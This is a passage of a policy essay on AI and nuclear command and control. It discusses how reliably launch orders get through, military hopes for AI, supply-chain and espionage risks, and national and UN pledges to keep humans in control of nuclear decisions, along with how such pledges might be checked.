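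PA = PLS × WSR × PTP × (1 − PCLIP)

In the formula, PA is the probability of arrival. PLS is the chance that the weapon survives until launch, and WSR is the chance that it works as designed. PTP is the chance that it gets through the enemy's defences, and PCLIP is the chance that it hits high ground on the way. The formula leaves out CCP, so it assumes that the order has already arrived and the crew has obeyed it.

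Hayes uses invented numbers, since the real ones are secret, to show how leaving out the crews could distort an estimate. If a missile works 90 percent of the time, and its crew receives and carries out the order 85 percent of the time, the chance of a successful launch is 0.90 × 0.85 = 0.765. Planners who ignored the crews would expect 90 successful launches from 100 such missiles but get about 76.

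Even the corrected figure can mislead, because it is only an average. If crews fail independently, for example by misreading a code, the number of working launches will almost always be between 64 and 89. But if the 15 percent is the chance that the whole network goes down, there will be either about 90 launches or none. The average is the same in both cases, but only the second would tempt an enemy to attack the network.

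The instruction also provides for measuring individual links. In exercises called Giant Ball, aircraft test their radio contact with the silos. Strategic Command grades a year's results by colour: 99 percent is green and anything below 96 percent is red. Hayes found no rule for converting these grades into a change in CCP. The services choose their own methods of calculating CCP, so a submarine's figure is hard to compare with a bomber's.

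Testers would need about 300 successes in a row to show with 95 percent confidence that a procedure works at least 99 percent of the time. Strategic Command has redacted the number of tests it requires. The Air Force rehearses silo launches twice a year, with crews turning their keys but no missiles launched. These rehearsals are realistic for the crews, but they don't include radio jamming or the bombing of relay stations.

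Hayes relies here on a 1987 analysis by Ashton Carter, later the US defence secretary. Carter argued that a single probability of connection is close to meaningless in a nuclear war, because connections would come and go as aircraft moved, batteries ran down and the enemy destroyed ground stations. Hayes concludes that such percentages could give commanders, and above all the president, false confidence and make them more willing to use nuclear weapons. The point about false confidence is persuasive, but the effect on willingness to use nuclear weapons is a guess, since a president with a few minutes to decide may never hear these figures.

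A more basic limitation is that CCP counts only genuine orders that fail. A service could raise its score by making authentication easier, and the score would not reflect the greater risk of a false order succeeding. The instruction also has no measure for AI or for performance during a cyberattack, although Strategic Command may have revised it since 2020.

### What American officers want from AI

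TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* (2025) reports that officers at a military conference that year suggested several uses for AI in the command network. Major General Ty Neuman of Air Force Global Strike Command wants it to find the fastest and most secure route for a message from the president to the forces. Colonel Ryan Rose of the Space Force suggested using it to predict maintenance needs and spot trends in cybersecurity. General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, had said in 2024 that AI could help him keep track of the state of his forces. The article also lists logistics as a possible use.

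These were hopes rather than descriptions of working systems, and Scharre and Depp mention continuing work only on cybersecurity. The table starts with the use where a mistake would probably cost most:

| Use | What a mistake could do | What would limit the damage |
|---|---|---|
| Routing orders | Delay an order or lose it | Sending it by other routes as well |
| Cyber defence | Miss an intruder, or cut off a healthy link | Letting the software advise but not disconnect anything |
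| Tracking the state of forces | Lead the president to choose missiles that are out of action | Reports from the crews |
| Maintenance | Leave a worn part in place | Routine inspections |
| Logistics | Send a spare part to the wrong base | A phone call |

Routing comes first only if the software replaces the present practice of sending an order over several channels at once. In the earlier example, three mediocre channels together lose one genuine order in a thousand. A program that picked a single route with a 98 percent chance of success would lose 20 in a thousand. If the program only added a route or changed the order in which operators tried them, its mistakes would do little harm.

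Neuman also said that a person must stay in the loop to make sure the data are right. But his argument for using AI was that no human operator could work out which of a hundred paths was safe. A person could therefore check that the message was correct, but would have to trust the AI's choice of route.

Cyber defence would move to the top of the table if the software could disconnect equipment by itself. Such a program learns what normal traffic looks like in peacetime, so during a real nuclear alert it might mistake the traffic the network was built to carry for a threat and start cutting links. Rose made the more modest suggestion that software report on trends to a person, who could ignore the report.

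There is even less public evidence about AI in the Russian network. Ryabikhin repeats an unconfirmed claim that Perimeter's central component uses AI software, but also writes that what people know about the system comes from rumours, mostly in the Western media.

### Suppliers, updates and isolated networks

Analogue equipment is immune to some modern cyberattacks, while digital equipment depends on many suppliers. A buyer can test a chip or a program but can't examine every step of how it was made. Cortino and Murphy want security designed in, starting with the chips.

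Russia has tried to reduce its dependence on foreign suppliers. CSIS reports that the military has moved to Astra Linux, an operating system under Russian control, though it is unclear how far this extends to the missile forces. Astra is still a version of Linux, which programmers around the world help write, and some Russian developers put language models made abroad on closed military networks. Both could contain flaws that closing the network would not remove.

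The cyber results of the most capable AI models in 2026 imply that attackers and defenders can find flaws faster in ordinary software, including software that military suppliers use. They do not show that a model could get into a network with no outside connection, where an attacker would still need a supplier, a maintenance visit or an insider. Success against common commercial systems is also weak evidence that a model could break into custom-built equipment that no model has encountered. Military planners should therefore worry first about suppliers and the people who bring updates into the network.

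Every update also makes earlier tests a little less relevant. If each of the roughly 250 components of the American system were updated once a year, and one update in a thousand introduced a serious fault, the chance of at least one such fault in a year would be 1 − 0.999²⁵⁰, or about 22 percent. A small example is the software fix of June 1980, which failed to detect the same fault three days later.

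Hayes also notes that if the services measured CCP with messages sent over an older type of satellite, the figure may not hold for a newer type. The services must report such changes and their effects, but the released text does not make clear how often they must retest the whole chain. Commanders could freeze all updates during a crisis, but that would leave any known flaw unfixed until the crisis ended.

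### Satellites with more than one kind of customer

Cortino and Murphy write that the American nuclear network uses both government and commercial infrastructure. Some of that infrastructure is telephone lines, and they don't say whether it also includes commercial satellites for launch orders. Hays writes that NC3 modernisation has to fit in with the Pentagon's "hybrid" space architecture, so the question of using commercial satellites will come up more often.

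Hundreds of commercial satellites would be much harder for an enemy to disable than a handful of specialised military ones.

If the same satellites carry civilian messages, orders for a conventional war and nuclear traffic, the United States could misread an attack on them. Russia might jam them to stop an army from directing its drones, and American officers might think it was trying to cut the president off from the missiles. Russia wouldn't know it was running this risk if it didn't know that the satellites carried nuclear traffic. Telling Russia would reduce the danger of a mistake, but would also show it which satellites to attack.

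A commercial operator can also change its software, prices or owner for reasons unrelated to nuclear weapons. Governments could write some protection into contracts, but it would be safer to use commercial satellites only as an extra route, so that losing them would never cut off the forces.

### Spying that looks like preparation for an attack

Countries routinely spy on each other's military networks. Reading messages and blocking them may require the same access, so a defender who finds an intruder often can't tell whether the aim is spying or sabotage. Cortino and Murphy warn that AI-enabled cyberattacks could look like an attack on the nuclear forces, and that the victim might blame the wrong country.

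Ryabikhin writes that experts have discussed using nuclear weapons to deter a massive cyberattack on command and warning systems, because such an attack could be a prelude to a nuclear strike. He also sees good reasons not to respond with nuclear weapons, including the difficulty of proving who was responsible. An ordinary spying operation is much smaller than the attack he describes, but its victim may not know how far it has spread.

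Discovering a spying program during a crisis can make this worse. Suppose one is planted in a command network three years before a crisis, and routine checks have a 1 percent chance of finding it each month. There is about a 70 percent chance that it is still there when the crisis begins. If a thorough search during the crisis then has a 50 percent chance of finding it, the overall chance that it is discovered during the crisis is about 35 percent.

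Better detection software would find more of these programs in calm years, which is a strong argument for using it before a crisis. If one is found during a crisis, investigators should establish when the intruder got in before anyone tells the president what the intrusion means. A break-in three years earlier would suggest spying, though a careful intruder may have altered the logs.

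## Promising human control and checking the promise

Software can take over much of the warning, advising and transmitting while a person still formally gives the order. Governments have responded mainly by promising that people will stay in control. All five nuclear powers recognised by the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) have made some version of this promise, as have India and Pakistan. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, a fact sheet updated in July 2026, describes a "broad but loose consensus". The promises vary a great deal in their wording and in what they would rule out.

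### What governments have promised

| Date | Who | What people are to control | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | United States, Britain and France | All actions "critical to informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons | None; a working paper for an NPT conference |
| October 2022 | United States, Nuclear Posture Review | The same actions, for decisions to start or end nuclear use | Executive policy, which a president can change |
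| November 2024 | Joe Biden and Xi Jinping | The decision to use nuclear weapons | None; a statement after a meeting |
| December 2024 | US Congress, section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for 2025 | The execution of the president's decision, through "positive human actions" | A statute, but worded as a statement of policy |
| December 2025 | UN General Assembly, resolution 80/23 | Nuclear command, control and communications systems as a whole | Not binding |
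| February 2026 | An unnamed Pentagon official | Decisions on whether to use nuclear weapons | None; a comment to a newspaper |
| Spring 2026 | Russia, report to the NPT conference | Human involvement is to be decisive "in the field of nuclear weapons" | None; a unilateral statement |
| Spring 2026 | United States, report to the NPT conference | Informing and executing the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use | None; a unilateral statement |

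No other country could enforce any of these. Even in the American statute, Congress wrote only that AI "should not compromise" the principle, which is weaker than a ban.

The differences in scope matter more. Under the Biden–Xi wording, a program that searches satellite images for missile plumes could run unsupervised, because it doesn't decide to use a nuclear weapon. Under the 2022 American wording, a person would have to be in the loop if the search counts as critical to informing the president. The statute's sentence about human action would not affect the program, because it concerns only what happens after the president has decided.

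An automatic launcher that nobody could switch off would break the promise in the American texts that cover ending nuclear use, even if a president had chosen to switch it on. This consequence may be unintended.

Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general who writes for the Arms Control Association, notes that the State Department's first draft of an international declaration on military AI included the 2022 wording on nuclear weapons. The published version does not mention nuclear weapons. He adds that the 2022 working paper never mentions AI.

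The standing of the 2022 posture review is unclear. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Won't Update Nuclear Posture Review* reports that the Pentagon's policy chief, Elbridge Colby, told senators in March 2026 that he had no plans for a formal new review and that the 2018 review was sufficient. In August, the Arms Control Association (2026) reported that a separate Nuclear Strategy Review was guiding a shift in policy and that Colby was arguing for limited nuclear options in regional crises. The report to the NPT conference is therefore better evidence of current American policy on human control than the 2022 review.

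### The Pentagon's statement of February 2026

The Pentagon restated its policy during a contract dispute with Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. Anthropic would not let the military use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted permission for "all lawful purposes" and threatened to blacklist the company. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic* (2026), a reprint from the Washington Post, reports that the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the military could use Claude to help shoot down an intercontinental missile if one were flying towards the United States.

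A defence official described Amodei's answer as an offer to work it out if the Pentagon called. Anthropic called this "patently false" and said it had agreed to let the military use Claude for missile defence. The accounts also differ on basic facts. The Post's article puts the meeting in January and describes an intercontinental ballistic missile, whereas *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) puts the exchange in early December and describes hypersonic missiles.

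The senior defence official told the Post that it remained policy to have "a human in the loop on all decisions on whether to employ nuclear weapons". Nobody in the dispute had proposed handing that decision to AI, and the official said the Pentagon was not considering any policy of doing so.

Michael asked about shooting down an incoming missile, which the statement doesn't cover because doing so isn't a decision to use nuclear weapons. But software that tracks the missile for an interceptor could also supply the information the president sees about the attack.

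### The vote at the United Nations

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in nuclear command, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). The Assembly demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command systems for as long as nuclear weapons exist. It urged nuclear-weapon states to publish policies ruling out systems that start a decision on nuclear use by themselves, and to voluntarily tell other countries how they are carrying them out.

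The resolution passed the Assembly's disarmament committee by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions, according to *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025). The full Assembly adopted it by 118 to 9, again with 44 abstentions. *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, a commentary from RSIS, a research school in Singapore, lists the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea among those against. China, India and Pakistan abstained.

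The United States, Britain and France voted against a demand for human control that they had apparently accepted three years earlier. One possible reason is that the Assembly demanded human control over whole command systems, which include radios, maintenance databases and cooling plants, while the three governments had promised it only over actions critical to a nuclear decision.

The best-known American explanation is for a vote on a different resolution. On the same day in November, the committee also approved a broader text on military AI. The United States opposed that text, although it had supported a similar one in 2024. Its delegation objected to the prospect of "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology". The same objection may well explain the American vote on nuclear command, but Klare quotes it only for the broader text. Britain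 and France were not among the five opponents of the broader text listed in the United Nations record, so they must have had some other objection to the nuclear resolution.

Moscow's reasons for its vote are unclear. It had already objected to terms such as "meaningful human control" in international agreements because they have no clear definition in international law. The resolution does not define "human control and oversight" either, which may have been part of the reason.

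The resolution's practical effect so far has been to put the subject on the provisional agenda of the Assembly's next session, in autumn 2026. RSIS values the resolution as a platform for continuing talks. The Observer Research Foundation's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026) describes it as a cautious step, limited by rivalry between the nuclear powers and by their uneven commitments. The resolution would be more useful if governments accepted its invitation to explain how they put human control into practice, since none of the promises in the table explains this.

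### The NPT conference and after

The NPT's members meet every five years to review the treaty. The 2026 conference, which ended on 22 May, was the third in a row to finish without an agreed document. The Arms Control Association's *NPT Review Conference Falls at Last Hurdle* (2026) blames disputes over Iran's nuclear programme and the US–Israeli war on Iran.

By then, the draft no longer included the language on human control. An earlier draft, Rev. 2, had called for "full and effective maintenance at all times of human control" over nuclear weapons. Elbahtimy's *One Day To Go* reports that the next draft replaced this with a general mention of discussions about the risks and benefits of new technologies. Even with agreement on Iran, the document would therefore not have included a promise on human control.

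InDepthNews reported that Russia alone had opposed the language on AI in earlier drafts. If so, Russia blocked a joint statement of a practice it had just told the same conference it already follows. Confirming the report would require conference records, because such drafts are mostly negotiated in private.

The treaty's nuclear-weapon states consulted again in the autumn, while Donald Trump was talking about denuclearisation, according to a 1 November headline on the Arms Control Today website. It is unclear whether they discussed AI. As of July, the Arms Control Association knew of no active talks among them on putting human control into practice.

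### What Moscow has said

Russia's report to the NPT conference comes closest to a pledge of human control from Moscow. It states that the president decides whether to use nuclear weapons, and that Russia ensures decisive human involvement and judgement, with strict control by its top military and political leaders. It calls this approach "an absolute constant" amid technological progress. *Messages from Moscow* (2026), a Strategic Simplicity newsletter article on the report, describes the statement as encouraging and apparently the first of its kind from Russia.

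This is an official statement in a treaty forum, so it carries some weight. But it describes what Russia says it does now, and the passage does not mention AI by name. Russia has made no binding commitment and has issued no joint statement with the United States like the one Biden made with Xi. It has made a "formal pledge" only if the term covers official declarations that others can quote back to it, such as the one the United States made in its own report.

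Russian officers give a similar account. Sergei Karakayev, who commands the missile forces, says that their control system is automated but not automatic, and that duty crews will stay. The Russian military writer Igor Fazletdinov also insists on keeping people in control. These statements seem to conflict with General Khalin's claim that Russia can retaliate in an automatic mode, but Khalin may be describing what the system can do, and Karakayev how it normally operates. Karakayev is better placed to know current policy, but he would have good reason to make the same statement even if an automatic mode existed, because a commander who wants obedient crews is unlikely to tell them that a machine could replace them.

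Russia also makes a fair point about defining human control over weapons with AI, which is that it can take several forms. It told the UN this while also saying that such control is an important constraint and that the person who decides to use force is responsible for its use. The United States has made a similar complaint about the phrase "human in the loop", but kept using it in its own nuclear promises.

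Dmitry Stefanovich, the Moscow analyst, warns that the idea of delegating decisions to machines could return if strategic stability worsens. His warning fits what happened in the 1980s, when Soviet officials feared a surprise attack and argued for automatic retaliation. A Russian statement made in 2026 is therefore least likely to hold if Russia's mobile launchers become easy to find or American missile defences become much better.

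### What "a human decides" leaves open

A president can decide too early whether to use nuclear weapons. If a leader switched a system to automatic mode on Monday and the system launched on Thursday, the government could claim that a human had made the decision, and on the narrowest reading of the Biden–Xi wording that claim might be right. Lowther and McGiffin's proposal, in which a president stores a response after the election, would also fit that reading.

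Software can also shape a decision without making it. Paul Dean worked on arms control at the State Department. Thubron's *US seeks assurance from China and Russia* reports that Dean publicly asked Beijing and Moscow to match the American promise. Now at the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, he told the Post that having a person in the loop is not enough, because what matters is how far AI affects that person's decision.

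Shanahan's main worry is that leaders may not know that AI has affected the assessments they receive. For example, an intelligence officer could use a language model to condense a hundred reports, a second officer could quote the summary in an assessment, and the assessment could reach the president with no mention of the model. This could all happen outside the nuclear command network, so a rule that keeps AI out of that network wouldn't prevent it. Shanahan would require officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. An article in War on the Rocks argues that errors can spread unnoticed through complex systems whether or not people remain in the loop.

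The problem is becoming less hypothetical. In March 2025 the head of US Strategic Command, Anthony Cotton, promised that AI would "remain subordinate to the authority and accountability vested in humans", but also said the command would use it to speed up decisions. A year later his successor told Congress that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to the command's mission and helped it to interpret vast amounts of data, according to the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). He didn't say that the software was part of the warning or launch systems. But staff who use it to interpret data pass their findings to others, and the promise in the American report to the NPT conference covers informing the president.

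### Four questions

SIPRI's *Advancing governance at the nexus* (2025) suggests that governments should define the exact level and degree of human control they require. Four questions about any person in the system would be a start:

1. Does this person have information that does not come from the machine?
2. Is there enough time to use it?
3. Can the person really refuse?
4. If the person does nothing, does the system do nothing?

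A person who fails the first question can only repeat what the machine reported. The fourth question is what happens if the person is asleep, confused, cut off or dead.

The table applies the questions to a duty officer at Russia's early-warning command centre and to an American president facing an attack by land-based missiles. The answers are based on public evidence about both systems and some guesswork about Russian procedure.

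| | Russian early-warning officer | American president |
|---|---|---|
| Independent information | Yes, once radars can detect the missiles; little before that | Some, through advisers who can ask about each sensor |
| Enough time | A few minutes, mostly before the radars can help | About seven minutes if the silo missiles are to escape; hours if not |
| Freedom to refuse | Can call the alarm false, but may not be able to stop it going up | Complete in law, and submarines would survive a decision to wait |
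| Nothing happens by default | No for the warning, yes for the launch | Yes, unless commanders hold secret authority to act alone |

The officer is in a weaker position than the phrase "human in the loop" implies. Like Petrov in 1983, the officer may be commenting on an alarm that senior people have already seen. A program that merged the satellite and radar data would also take away the officer's independent information.

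The president does better, mainly because submarines could still retaliate later if the president refused to launch. A president who believed that refusing would leave the country defenceless would not really be free to refuse. The weakness is the short time to decide, which a government could extend without any software by deciding that it is willing to lose the silo missiles.

A Russian president's answers to these questions change during a crisis. Before the preliminary command, nothing can launch if the president is silent. Afterwards, the president's silence is one of the conditions for retaliation. In the automated mode, officers at a command post would still have to give the order, so the fourth question then applies to them. In a fully automatic mode, nobody in the system would pass it.

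Some of this can be measured. A warning centre could insert convincing false alarms into its exercises without telling the officers, and count how many they reject. Rejecting 59 out of 59 would show with 95 percent confidence that they reject at least 95 percent of such alarms (0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.05). The centre would also have to insert simulated attacks, because an officer who rejected everything would otherwise get a perfect score. There is no comparable record of how presidents respond to false alarms.

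### Why a missile is easier to check than a program

Under New START, inspectors could visit a base and count the warheads on a missile. Each country could also count the other's silos using satellites. A missile takes years to replace, so a count would still be useful a month later.

Software has none of these advantages. A technician can copy a program in seconds and change it after the inspectors leave, so even a government willing to show its source code could not prove that the same code was running in its bunker. A trained model is even harder to check, because it is a very large set of numbers that an inspector can't read as instructions. The inspector would have to test it, and tests cover only the cases that somebody thought of.

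Cryptography solves a small part of the problem. An inspector could compute a fingerprint of an approved program, a short number that changes if anyone alters a single character. Later the inspector could have the computer in the bunker report the fingerprint of the program it is running. But the inspector would have to trust that the computer had calculated the number from that program and not repeated a stored one. The check would also not detect a second computer in the next room.

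Physical arrangements are easier to inspect than code. If two people have to close a switch by hand before a launch order can pass, an inspector can look at the switch and follow the cable, although somebody could later add a cable that bypasses the switch. But no government is likely to let foreigners inspect its wartime command post.

*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) acknowledges that an agreement on AI would be hard to verify, and looks to self-imposed limits by states to manage the risk. Those limits still need checking, but the job falls to a country's own legislators, auditors and senior officers, who can see things that a rival's inspectors never will. Congress, for example, can ask the head of Strategic Command what "integral" means.

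### Which proposals are worth pursuing

The War on the Rocks article urges states to go beyond "mere prescriptive commitments to human oversight". One way is to set a numerical limit on failure, for example that the chance of a wrongful launch in any year must be less than one in a million. Testing alone could not prove this, because it would take about three million years of operation without a failure to establish it with 95 percent confidence.

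Engineers would have to calculate the figure from the failure rates of the parts, and the result would depend heavily on whether the parts can fail together. Suppose a wrongful launch requires three safeguards to fail, each with a 1-in-200 chance in a given year. If the failures are independent, the chance is one in eight million, well inside the limit. If one in a hundred failures of the first safeguard also disables the other two, the chance is at least one in 20,000, far outside the limit. Nobody knows such numbers well for a system that has never been used in a nuclear war, and a minister might remember the one in eight million but forget that it assumes independent failures. The calculation is still worth doing, because engineers have to look for shared causes of failure to complete it.

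A simpler rule would keep AI away from the launch functions. Software could advise, but not create, approve or alter a launch order. Governments would give up little by accepting this rule, since none admits to wanting AI there. Its drafters would have to decide whether planning software that changes targets counts as altering an order. In Arms Control Today's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), Daryl Kimball proposes technical talks on automated "firebreaks" to stop actions by AI from leading to nuclear escalation. A faulty firebreak could also block a genuine order, so commanders would want a way to bypass it, which would worry inspectors.

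Separation does not address the bigger risk, which is that a warning program can mislead a president without touching the launch system. The rule therefore needs to be paired with one for warning and advice, such as separate assessments for satellites and radars, or Shanahan's rule on disclosure. The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human “In the Loop”* (2024) similarly argues that existing initiatives do not adequately address the new routes to escalation that decision-support software creates.

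Exchanges on testing might achieve more while revealing less. Russian and American engineers could compare how they test warning software and build realistic false alarms for exercises, without showing each other any code. Neither side would have to trust the other, because each could try the methods itself. The exchange would have to stay general, since a detailed list of the conditions that fool a warning system would help an attacker. Each side also benefits if the other's warning system works well, which is unusual in arms control.

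The political prospects are poor. After the NPT conference, Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said that the conditions for a substantive strategic dialogue were "currently fundamentally lacking". According to Strategic Simplicity, Russia also rules out in its report working on risk reduction through the group of nuclear-weapon states, but says it will keep measures including notifications and communication lines. An exchange between engineers would probably have to begin unofficially or through one of those surviving channels.

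Unilateral declarations are the easiest proposal to carry out, and governments have already made several. More specific ones would be more useful. A government could state that no warning can lead to a launch order until officers have compared data from two kinds of sensor, and that nobody will switch on an automatic mode in peacetime. The United States told the NPT conference that it had held a voluntary event to discuss its national report. Other governments could use such events to ask what "in the loop" means for a specific step, such as assessing a satellite warning.

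Kimball also suggests moving away from plans that call for prompt retaliation. That would help more than most rules about software, because it would give the president more time regardless of which program raised the alarm. Military planners would resist this proposal the most, especially in Russia, which depends more on land-based missiles.

### The case against promises nobody can check

A sceptic would say that all this changes very little. A government can build an automatic system and still say that humans are in control. The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret for years. The promise is easy to make, and the governments that made it in 2022 voted against it in 2025. It could also do harm by making people feel that they had dealt with the problem while the software spread through intelligence and warning, which the promise hardly covers.

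An American planner should not take a conference report's description of human control as a constant as proof that Russia has no automatic mode. Shanahan notes that the mere belief that the other side has reduced human oversight could be destabilising. A vague promise does little to prevent that belief.

Still, a promise also influences officials inside the government that makes it. An officer asked to approve a system that launches without human action can cite the policy and refuse, or at least demand that someone senior change it in writing. Members of Congress can use Section 1638 to question officials. In February 2026, while the Pentagon was fighting a company for the freedom to use AI as it liked within the law, it still made a point of repeating that nuclear decisions were different. That proves little about what it would do in a war, but it suggests that abandoning the policy openly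 would be awkward.

Governments also have less reason to cheat on this promise than on a limit on warheads. Hidden warheads would be useful to the side that had them, but a secret automatic launcher would deter nobody, and its owner would bear much of the risk if it went wrong. A government that fears losing its leaders before they can order retaliation still has reason to cheat, and Moscow has more cause for that fear than Washington. A deep bunker staffed by officers reduces that fear while keeping a person in the decision, so American planners who want Russia to keep its promise have some reason to be glad that Object 1335 is hard to destroy.
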